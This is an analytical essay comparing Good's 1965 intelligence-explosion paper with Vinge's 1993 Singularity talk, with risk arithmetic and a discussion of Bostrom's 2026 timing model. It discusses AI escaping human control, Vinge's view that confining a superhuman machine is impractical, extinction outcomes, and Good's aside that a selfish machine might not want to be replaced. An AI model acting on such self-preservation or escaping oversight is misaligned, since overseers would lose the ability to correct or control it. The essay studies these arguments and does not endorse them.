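# How the intelligence explosion argument changed from I. J. Good (1965) to Vernor Vinge (1993)

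## The two authors and their two texts

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Two texts made the idea well known, and they open with opposite views of what such machines would mean for humanity. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added, "Shortly after, the human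 era will be ended."

Vinge quoted Good's argument and thought that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". So the two men agree about the mechanism, but they disagree about nearly everything else in the argument, including why anyone would build such a machine and whether it would do what people told it to.

### Good and the paper of 1965

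Good (1916–2009) spent most of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists him there from 1941 to 1945 as main statistician, first under Alan Turing and then under two other chiefs. He was one of seven people who helped design the second model of Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking German teleprinter ciphers, and he produced more than half of the theory for its use. Colossus took over some difficult thinking in an emergency, and James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests that Good's hopes for another such machine go back to this experience. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who interviewed Good's friends after his death, concedes that the connection between Bletchley Park and the 1965 paper is indirect.

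Early work on neural networks influenced Good more directly. He advised IBM for a few weeks in 1958 or 1959, and part of his job was to evaluate the Perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons, which learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Barrat quotes Good as saying later that he had thought such networks "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine".

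That interest fills most of the 1965 paper, which runs from page 31 to page 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a technical series. Going by the table of contents, Good gave about four of those pages to a section called "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value" and about twenty to cell assemblies and subassemblies, which are groups of neurons that work together. The psychologist Donald Hebb had used them to explain thought, and Good was modifying Hebb's theory. Good's stated purpose was "to take more of the magic out of the brain", because he believed that anyone who wanted to design an ultraintelligent machine would first have to understand more about human thinking. He made the famous argument about an explosion in a few sentences near the front. It reads as a reason to care about the theory of the brain that follows, which may be why he asserted several of the argument's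 steps without defending them.

The volume's 1965 date is also a little misleading, because Good was already presenting the argument in the autumn of 1962 and had an earlier version of it in 1959. In a footnote, which the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, he traced the paper to two talks, the first in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963 at a general meeting of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers. He finished a draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. At that time he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research body. By the time the paper came out he was at Oxford, and in 1967 he left for Virginia Tech, where he spent the rest of his career.

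### Vinge and the talk of 1993

Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he retired to write full-time. He had been publishing science fiction since June 1965, the year of Good's paper. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), an obituary in the trade magazine Locus, credits him with introducing the concept of the technological singularity.

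Vinge's fiction supplied some of the evidence for his argument. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". When they extrapolated carefully, they reached minds greater than their own and could not take the story further. Nine of the thirty entries in his list of sources are works of fiction, two of them his own. A novelist's failure to imagine what comes after superhuman intelligence is direct evidence of the limits of novelists, but only indirect evidence about the future. Good would probably still have been sympathetic. Just after his own argument about the explosion, he wrote that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted by flyingpenguin).

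Vinge had first written about the Singularity ten years before his 1993 talk. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own nonfiction, he describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He gave the 1993 talk as a keynote speaker at VISION-21, a symposium in Ohio on 30 and 31 March. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the event. According to the catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted to encourage thinking about the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge's message was awkward for that audience. He told them that even interplanetary empires, let alone galactic ones, now seemed to belong to whoever came after humans, and that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away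 "instead of twenty".

NASA printed the symposium text of the talk in the conference proceedings, and a slightly changed version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. The text in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), is edited differently from the symposium text and seems to be the magazine version. Its changes matter for a comparison with Good. It has no abstract, so it lacks the sentence about the end of the human era. It also omits a remark that a superhuman machine under safe confinement would be "I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with a dose of caution", and a passage about a rule of Good's for treating one's inferiors. All quotations from Vinge's argument below come from the symposium text. Quotations from Good come from his own paper, since Vinge shortened the passage he borrowed.

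### Three terms

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A program that beats every chess champion does not qualify, because chess is only one activity, and neither does a machine that matches an average engineer at everything, because it would have to far surpass the best engineer. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so any machine that meets the definition is already a better designer of machines than any person, and Good needs no separate argument to show it. The definition does not establish whether such a machine is possible or how to build the first one.

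Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in machine intelligence that he expected once machines designed machines. The explosion is driven by a self-improvement loop, in which each machine designs a better one, which then does the same. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Vinge used the term "the Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he called "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at zero. Vinge acknowledged that the word had been applied to history before. He cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled John von Neumann speaking of accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge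 thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that goes faster and faster, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, progress would end in a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

Good's and Vinge's terms differ in meaning. An ultraintelligent machine would bring about Vinge's Singularity, because it would be a greater-than-human intelligence, but the Singularity does not require such a machine. It could arrive through people whose minds technology had enlarged, with no separate thinking machine, and the first greater-than-human mind need not "far surpass" anybody. Vinge also named the Singularity after the point where prediction fails, whereas Good's terms make no claim about foresight. Good had similar doubts but raised them only as asides. He expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's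 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), and he asked of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### What the two arguments share

The part of the argument on which both men rely fits in three lines:

1. People create a machine that surpasses them in intelligence.
2. That machine designs better machines.
3. Human intelligence falls far behind.

Vinge would widen the first line to include minds that are not machines, but he accepts the sequence. The sequence does not show whether the explosion would be good or bad for people. The third line compares two levels of ability, and a gap in ability does not determine how the abler party treats the other. Parents with a brilliant child may be outclassed at everything by the time they are seventy, and they may be very well off or quite neglected, depending on the child. Whether people should want the explosion depends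 on other things, such as what the machines would be trying to do and what would become of people if nobody built them.

Good (1959) described the same sequence in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report he wrote around the time of his work for IBM. Once people have a good enough machine, they set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" follows, the machines take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody needs to work any more. Good wrote that the result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He opened his 1965 paper with the hopeful sentence about survival, but still made that hope conditional on the machine being docile.

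Good seems to have changed his mind again near the end of his life. In 1998 he wrote some biographical notes for an award ceremony, but nobody read them out. His assistant later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes Good as suspecting by then that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" because of international competition. These are private notes that reached print through one writer, so they are weak evidence of a considered position. Still, Good does not take back the self-improvement loop in the lines that Barrat prints. Over four decades he held to the same three lines while his forecast went from open to hopeful to grim. The forecast must then depend on the other premises, and Good's paper and Vinge's talk differ most on those.

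Good and Vinge need to be compared on six points. Three of these each involve a claim that only one of them made central. The table uses short names for these claims: the rescue claim, the docility proviso and the competition premise.

| Point | Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Why build it | The rescue claim: human survival depends on building the machine early | No appeal to rescue; every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage |
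| Self-improvement loop | The machine designs better machines, and an explosion "unquestionably" follows | The same step, with each round possibly faster than the last |
| Routes and dates | A machine, most likely with artificial neural circuitry; more probable than not within the twentieth century | Computers, networks, human-computer interfaces or biology; a surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 |
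| Obedience | The docility proviso: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control | The machine would not be humankind's tool, and confinement is impractical |
| Competition | Absent from the core passage | The competition premise: rivalry ensures that someone will build it, whatever laws or fears stand against it |
| Outcome | The last invention that people need ever make | The end of the human era, with physical extinction as one possibility |

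## Good's claim that human survival depends on the machine

Good first claimed that human survival depended on the machine in his 1965 paper. He had described the intelligence explosion twice before without saying this. In 1959 he treated the explosion as something that could turn out well or badly, and in 1962 as a source of scientific plenty. In both years he said almost nothing about any danger the machine would save people from.

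### The explosion without the rescue

The earliest version comes at the end of a lecture Good gave at IBM on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed in June 1959. Most of the lecture is about neurons and the Perceptron. On the last page before the references, he left open whether the outcome would be Utopia or extermination, and the machines were the only possible cause of extermination he mentioned.

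Good worried about how quickly the transition to intelligent machines would happen. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that the transition from no good machines to a large number of excellent ones would then be very short. He therefore valued work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He could still want the ultraintelligent machine early, because he proposed to lengthen the transition by starting on weaker machines sooner, not by holding back the strong one. But his emphasis changed between 1959, when he wanted people to have time to get used to the machines, and 1965, when he wrote as if people needed the machines soon.

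Good was much more cheerful in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short 1962 essay for the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The same methods would then produce one with a baby's latent intelligence, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, he expected medicine to "make giant strides every month", with human scientists perhaps playing only a minor part.

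The machines of 1962 also had a political job. Good thought that they could make useful political and economic suggestions if people motivated them properly, and that they would need to do so to make up for "the problems created by their own existence". He gave two examples. By eliminating disease the machines would cause overpopulation, and by designing efficient robots they would cause unemployment. As an argument for rescue this is weak, since a world without the machines would not have had either problem. (It would still have had the diseases.)

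Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, or "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But if America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He thought this could lead to world government.

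Good's tone is joking, but this is the closest he came before 1965 to the idea that the machine would prevent a war. The idea depends mostly on the assumption he marks with "presumably". He supports it by arguing that machines in communication could act as one machine, without the slow speech on which human committees depend. That makes a merger efficient for machines with the same goals. An American machine and a Soviet machine that served their respective governments would have different goals, and if they merged against the wishes of both governments, neither government was in control of its machine. Two loyal machines might still negotiate a settlement that suited both sides, but this would be ordinary diplomacy with more intelligent negotiators, and it could fail for the usual reasons.

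Good's remarks about failure are the best sign that he did not yet believe human survival depended on the machine. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". The hope of an explosive development in science would then rest on specially bred human geniuses. Someone who thought people needed the machine to survive would not describe life without it as something to be satisfied with. But Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, so he may not have thought very hard about the alternative.

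### What Good argued in 1965 and what he asserted

In the opening paragraph of his 1965 paper, Good gives no reason for his claim that human survival depends on the machine. He uses the claim as a premise to argue that the reader should want a better theory of the brain, since survival requires the machine and the machine requires such a theory.

The paragraph does end with a hint: "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." In ancient plays, a deus ex machina was a god lowered onto the stage by a crane to resolve a plot that the characters could not. Good had used the phrase in 1962, when he wrote that machines giving sensible political and economic advice would at last provide an effective deus ex machina. So he seems to have pictured the machine in his 1965 paper as an adviser too, one that could work out what people should do about problems they had been unable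 to solve.

Good returned to survival in his section on the value of ultraintelligent machines. He cited another writer's estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. In the same passage, he admitted that the value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant. He also expected the machines to create social problems, but thought they might solve both those and the problems that microbes and people had already caused.

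In outline, Good argued that people face serious problems, some natural and some of their own making, and that a machine that thinks better than they do could solve them. But he did not specify which of these problems would wipe out humanity, how likely that was, or why it would happen soon. He also shifted between a stronger and a much weaker claim. In the paper's first sentence, survival depends on the machine, which means that people will not survive without it. In the passage about value, the machine gives people a good chance of surviving, which leaves open the possibility that they could survive without it.

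The examples of danger that readers now associate with the sentence come mainly from Barrat, who took Good to mean that problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war were so numerous and complex that only better-than-human thinking could save people. This reading is reasonable, though the examples are Barrat's, and the dates give it some support. Good gave the first of the two talks behind the paper in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he finished his draft the following April. He probably wrote the cheerful essay before the crisis and the grim sentence after it, but the dates alone cannot establish that the crisis changed his mind.

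Good's own account is better evidence, though it dates from 1998. In private notes that Barrat printed, Good described the sentence about survival as his words during the Cold War. By 1998 he no longer believed it. Nuclear war is therefore the most likely danger he had in mind, but it is still unclear how the machine was supposed to prevent one.

### The comparison of risks behind the claim

Whether the machine improves people's chances depends on a comparison that Good never wrote down. It needs three probabilities, all for the same period and the same kind of catastrophe:

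- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if nobody builds the machine.
- *q* is the chance that the machine itself brings catastrophe.
- *r* is the chance that some other catastrophe happens anyway, given that the machine does not bring one.

If people build the machine, they first run the risk *q*. If they get through that, which has a probability of 1 − *q*, they still face the remaining risk *r*. The total is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*, and building the machine lowers the risk only if

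*q* + (1 − *q*)*r* < *p*, which is the same as *q* < (*p* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.30 and *r* is 0.05. The break-even value of *q* is then 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. Imagine 100 worlds like ours. If none of them builds the machine, 30 end in catastrophe. If all of them build it and *q* is 0.20, the machine destroys 20 and other causes destroy 4 of the remaining 80. The total is 24, so building is the better choice. If *q* is 0.30, the total is between 33 and 34, so not building is better.

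The answer moves a good deal with the inputs. The figures in this table are invented too.

| Risk without the machine (*p*) | Other risk that remains with it (*r*) | Highest machine risk worth taking (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The last row shows Good's opening sentence taken literally. If people are certain to perish without the machine, then any machine with the slightest chance of going well is worth building, even one with a 99% probability of killing everybody. Whether the machine was likely to be docile would then hardly affect the decision. Good clearly thought docility mattered, so he presumably did not mean the sentence literally, and the weaker claim about a good chance of survival is the one to examine.

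The third row, where the machine leaves the other dangers as they were, is more awkward for Good. A machine that cures diseases removes the threat from microbes more or less directly. But wars come from the decisions of governments, so a machine that gives advice can prevent one only if governments take the advice. Good recognized this in his 1962 essay, where he wrote that the machines would be politically useful provided that people clothed the suggestions in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". If the advice is excellent but nobody follows it, *r* stays close to *p* and almost no risk from the machine is worth taking. If one side uses the machine to design weapons, *r* could exceed *p*.

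The break-even value of *q* also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Good wrote of "the survival of man", but a nuclear war in the 1960s might have killed hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone. Suppose the chance of such a war was 30%, but only one such war in ten would have ended the species. Then *p* is 0.03, and if the machine cuts the danger in the same proportion as before, *r* is 0.005. The break-even value falls from 26% to about 2.5%. Someone who wants to save civilisation can accept a much more dangerous machine than someone who wants to save the species, provided the machine's failures would be no worse than the war. But a machine that turned against people might well leave no survivors to rebuild, which makes the trade even worse.

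### What "early" adds

A person can accept that people should eventually build the machine but deny that they should hurry. Each year of delay adds to the risk from the outside danger, but it also gives people more time to make the machine safer. Waiting improves the chance of survival only while *q* is falling faster than the outside danger accumulates.

Let *h* be the chance of an outside catastrophe in a given year, and treat *r* as fixed. An outside catastrophe during the wait makes the outcome worse only if the machine would have gone well, so waiting a year adds about *h*(1 − *q*) to the total risk and subtracts the amount by which *q* falls. A risk of 30% over fifty years, spread evenly, is about 0.7% a year. If *q* is now 20%, a year's wait adds 0.7% × 0.8, or roughly 0.6 of a percentage point. People should therefore wait if a year of safety work would lower *q* to 18%, but build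 if it would lower *q* only to 19.8%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a version of this rule to a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to build is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Good did not estimate how high the outside danger was each year or how quickly people would learn about safety by waiting. To show that people should build the machine early, and not just that they should build it, he would have needed to show that the yearly danger was high or that waiting would teach them little. His proviso gives some support to the second claim, because if the machine has to tell people how to keep it under control, perhaps they cannot learn much about control until they have one. But they would then be relying on advice from a machine they did not yet know how to control, and it is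 hard to see why that risk would be small.

The first option fits the dates poorly, because the danger of October 1962 was concentrated in a couple of weeks, and no research programme could have delivered a machine in that time. Good guessed in the 1962 essay that all this would happen in 1978. Even on that timetable, people would have had to survive another decade and a half of the Cold War without the machine's help.

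People got through it, and the rest of the Cold War, without an ultraintelligent machine. This is weaker evidence against Good than it looks, because people would probably survive a 30% risk of disaster, and if they hadn't, nobody would be around to consider the question. It does count against the literal claim that survival depends on the machine. If catastrophe without the machine had been 95% likely by now, people would have had only a one in twenty chance of surviving this long. A defender of Good could reply that he never said when "early" ran out, but if the deadline can be postponed indefinitely, his claim gives people little reason to hurry.

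### Nuclear war in Vinge's writings

Vinge also referred to survival in the subtitle of his 1993 talk, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, but he meant surviving the machine that Good had thought would save humanity. When Vinge quoted Good's argument, he began with the definition of an ultraintelligent machine and left out the paper's first sentence. That omission alone would mean little, since he wanted the passage for its mechanism, but he also named no danger in the talk that superhuman intelligence would avert. From the human point of view, he said, the change would be an exponential runaway "beyond any hope of control".

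Vinge did consider what would happen if the Singularity never came. People would have extremely powerful hardware in which nothing ever woke up, and they would probably regard the period as a golden age, although progress would have ended. In the comparison above, this future has a low *p*. A machine would have little to rescue people from, so one with any serious chance of destroying them would not be worth building.

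The end of the Cold War may partly explain why Vinge did not repeat Good's claim that humanity needed the machine to survive. The Soviet Union had dissolved fifteen months before Vinge spoke, and the danger that probably lay behind Good's sentence must have seemed much smaller. But Vinge had not made the claim in 1983 either, when the Cold War was at one of its tensest points. His *Omni* piece of that January does mention nuclear war, but as a convenience for novelists. He suggested that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible, because the war would delay the arrival of minds that no author could write about.

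Vinge came much closer to Good's claim in a later lecture for the Long Now Foundation. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined that nobody ever worked out how to write the software for machine intelligence. In this scenario, large automation projects fail one after another, demand for better hardware disappears, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts are asking where the Singularity went. He saw a few consolations, such as time for human minds to catch up with what they had already discovered. But he also thought that humanity's chances of surviving the century might become "more dubious", because the threats from war and environmental damage would remain.

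Of all wars, Vinge most feared a nuclear one. He called the years from 1970 to 1990 a narrow passage, in which the great powers might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, perhaps without anyone making a conscious political decision to start. He thought a return to mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other, was very plausible, and "a very plausible civilization killer" if environmental stress contributed to it. He doubted the best-known claims about nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet). The planning frightened him, because strategists kept raising the level of damage they would accept. He could think of no other threat in which people applied their genius so explicitly to destroying themselves.

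Vinge sketched three futures without a Singularity. One was a return to the nuclear standoff, and another was a golden age with a smaller and richer population. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this more plausible than the golden age. He conceded that nobody can say much about how deep or long such collapses would be, but he thought the worst might well leave no survivors. He was much gloomier than in 1993 about a future without the machines.

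This gives Good one half of what he needed, a substantial *p*. It would be a mistake to credit Vinge with the other half. He did say in 2007 that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future", which can sound like an endorsement. But it means that if people avoid catastrophe, a Singularity is probably what they will get. It does not mean that if they get a Singularity, they will probably avoid catastrophe. (Most people who come home from a war have been soldiers, but it does not follow that being a soldier is a good way to come home from one.)

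Vinge looked to self-sufficient settlements in space to rescue people, though he said they were neither a substitute for the Singularity nor a way to evade it. His case for them has the same form as Good's case for the machine. He accepted that a real space programme would be dangerous in the short term, because cheap access to space is very close to a capability for mass destruction. He hoped this danger was small compared with the long-term safety that settlements would bring. Vinge therefore had no objection in principle to taking one risk to escape another, but he never made that argument for superhuman intelligence.

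### The rescue claim in 2026

Bostrom gives the fullest recent statement of the claim that human survival depends on the machine. He writes about superintelligence, which he declines to define precisely but which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Good could have given some of the same reasons. A superintelligence that shared people's aims could advise on decisions that affect the whole world, help to avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, and Bostrom expects the background danger to humanity to grow as other powerful technologies appear. But his argument rests mainly on ageing and disease, which kill about 170,000 people a day. Responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

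He compares the choice to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation is unlikely to die on any given day but will die of the disease before long. The operation might kill the patient or add many years of life. In his simplest model, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit is 33%.

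The 97% is much higher than the 26% in the earlier illustration, mostly because Bostrom considers the survival of individuals rather than the species. Good wrote about the survival of man, and it is very uncertain whether the species will die out without the machine. Bostrom counts the people now alive, all of whom will certainly die without it. His case is in effect the last row of the table, where *p* is 1 and almost any gamble is worth taking. Good's sentence is much easier to defend if "man" means each living person, but he probably didn't mean that. On that reading, nuclear war would also have been one of the less important reasons for building the machine.

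The same change makes waiting more dangerous in Bostrom's timing model, which gives everyone the same constant risk of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. With 40 years left on average, that risk is one in 40, or 2.5%, compared with the outside danger of 0.7% in the earlier example. This assumption overstates the harm of a short delay, because most people are not yet old and actual deaths, at 170,000 a day, come to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. In the model, safety work can also lower the risk of launching, and the best delay is usually a few years at most. The longest delays come when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, people usually gain nothing by waiting. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, it is best never to launch. Caring less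 about the distant future also lengthens the delay, as long as life after superintelligence is longer but not much better. For many settings, Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it in full, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The main reply is that these sums leave out everyone who is not yet born. If the species dies out, all the people who would have lived later are lost too, so a small reduction in that risk could be worth a delay in which the living lose some years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if future people count, but he limits the 2026 paper to existing people and leaves the other analysis for later work. According to a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that work might never get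 done, and anyone who wants to know the best timeline all things considered would have to include factors he does not cover.

The simple model is also hard to accept even if only people now alive count. Because it compares averages, it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. Killing 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Few people would agree to that, and many who would be tempted by the original gamble would probably refuse. The choice also differs from a patient's decision to have surgery, because the patient risks only his own life and can refuse, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everybody.

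In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has less time left than Bostrom's average person and should be keener on a gamble that might give him centuries more life. Instead, he worries that AI might kill him before he is 65. "Accelerationism" is a little strong for a paper that recommends waiting in many cases, but Häggström is right that the paper mostly favours haste.

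Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic disagreement with Bostrom. They think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present knowledge. If *q* is above 97%, launching is the wrong choice even by Bostrom's simple calculation. But according to Bostrom, they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses would help make the transition safe. If he has read them correctly, even two of the machine's firmest opponents reject only the word "early" in Good's sentence.

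How much risk is reasonable therefore depends heavily on whose survival is at stake. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post that weighs the risk from AI against the other risks to humanity, arrives at a much lower acceptable risk than Bostrom does. Its author was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. But people who mainly valued their own survival should be willing to accept more. An advance in safety research might therefore persuade such people to launch the machine sooner, at a risk that they find acceptable but humanity should not.

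## The self-improvement step that both arguments share

The hope of rescue and the fear of extinction both assume a machine far more capable than people. Good and Vinge both expected the self-improvement loop to produce such a machine quickly, but they argued for this only briefly. Good gave the argument in a single sentence after his definition, and Vinge gave it in a paragraph and a quotation from Good.

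### Good's inference

Spread out, the inference has five lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design "even better machines".
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

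Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 4 very nearly follows from line 3. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that far surpasses them at design should be able to improve on their work, unless their design was already the best possible. There is also a small gap in the inference, because large computers are designed by organisations, and a machine could be better than every individual engineer at IBM but worse than the whole company. Good could close this gap by having several machines work together, so it seems fair to accept that ultraintelligent machines could design one better machine.

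For an explosion to occur, the self-improvement step has to repeat, the gains have to stay large enough, and each round has to be short enough. Good did not defend any of these assumptions in his famous passage. In 1959 he wrote that an explosion would "clearly" occur, and in 1962 and 1965 he wrote "unquestionably", but he never gave a figure for how much better each machine would be than the last or how long it would take to design.

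The assumption that the step repeats is the easiest of these to defend. The second machine is better than the first, so by the same reasoning it should be able to design a third. But Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine compares machines only with people. A machine could be better than its predecessor at most things but no better at design, and then the process would stall.

The machine must also be willing to design a successor. Good remarked in his 1962 essay that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Yet in a note to the same essay he considered whether a brain above a certain size would face "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can. He thought such problems might explain why genius is allied to madness and why people are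 not much cleverer than they are. He preferred to explain the first by the bad treatment that geniuses and madmen often suffer when young, and the second by the size of the human head, which may be about as large as it can get without making its owner top-heavy. A limit on head size would not apply to machines, so he had some reason for optimism, though his explanations were guesses.

Good set a fairly low standard for speed. In another note to the 1962 essay, he explains that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A steady process could meet that standard if it was fast enough, even if each round took as long as the one before and capability did not grow without limit.

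Even this condition might be hard to meet with the kind of machine Good had in mind. He thought its training might resemble a baby's, with demonstration and reinforcement first and conversation later. If every new machine needs such training, a round lasts at least as long as the training, however quickly the previous machine finished the design. Good expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons, so a machine taught by another machine might learn very quickly, but one that depended on human teachers could learn only as fast as they could teach.

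At the end of the essay, one of the anthology's editors added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even an excellent artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. His example was psychical research, which may have made little progress for other reasons, but his point is a good one. If designing better minds becomes that kind of problem, even a very intelligent machine could take a long time to do it.

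### Good's reply to Bowden

The loop cannot start unless someone thinks the first machine is worth building. In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that a machine only as clever as a person would not be worth building, because having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence at double the cost. He took Bowden's remark as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

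The doubling is a strong claim. If it holds, there is no long period in which machines are as intelligent as people but not worth having. But the same money would buy two ordinary machines, and two average engineers working together are not the equal of Newton. Good therefore needs extra hardware in a single machine to improve the quality of its thinking, not just the quantity. His closest approach to an argument for this was his 1962 guess that going from a baby's latent intelligence to a baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to the price. That guess fits what we know of people, since Newton's brain cannot have used much more energy than his neighbours' brains did. However, Newton did not far surpass everyone at everything, and the range of human ability gives little idea of how much it would cost to go beyond it.

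Vinge made almost the same argument but left out the price. He wrote that if people can create a machine equivalent to a human, "there is little doubt that beings more intelligent can be constructed shortly thereafter."

### What Vinge cut and what he added

Vinge stated the self-improvement step in his own words before he quoted Good. He expected progress to be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he saw "no reason why" that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He was less certain than Good that the loop would run, and seeing no reason against it did not give him a reason to expect it. But he made a bolder claim about how the loop would run, with each round shorter than the last. Good's passage does not include this claim.

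Vinge's quotation from Good joins two separate passages. After the first, Vinge cut Good's remarks that writers outside science fiction seldom make this point and that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously. This is an odd omission for a novelist, especially since he went on to say that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the idea's impact. He may have wanted to save space.

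The second cut affects how Good comes across. Vinge ended the quotation with a full stop after "the last invention that man need make". Good went on to give the reason, that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion, and in the next sentence, which organism.earth prints, he wrote of an unimaginable change in society. Vinge's complaint that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences is fair judging by the passage alone, but anyone who knew Good only from Vinge's quotation would miss that he too thought the result would be beyond imagining.

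Vinge based the shrinking time scale on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, he said, but often no faster than natural selection works. In natural selection, "the world acts as its own simulator", because a design is tested only when an animal lives or dies with it. People can run the test in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as great a change as the one from animals to people.

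Vinge's analogy is a good argument for one large jump in speed. It does not show that each new machine would bring a further jump, which Vinge needs to get a series of ever-shorter rounds. The jump from natural selection to human foresight happened once, and people did not go on to redesign their own brains at an increasing pace.

Foresight also helps only where the simulation is accurate. An engineer who cannot predict how a new chip will behave has to make one and test it, and the world is again acting as its own simulator. Suppose a redesign takes a year of thought and a year of building and testing. A machine that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about half a minute, but the redesign would still take a year.

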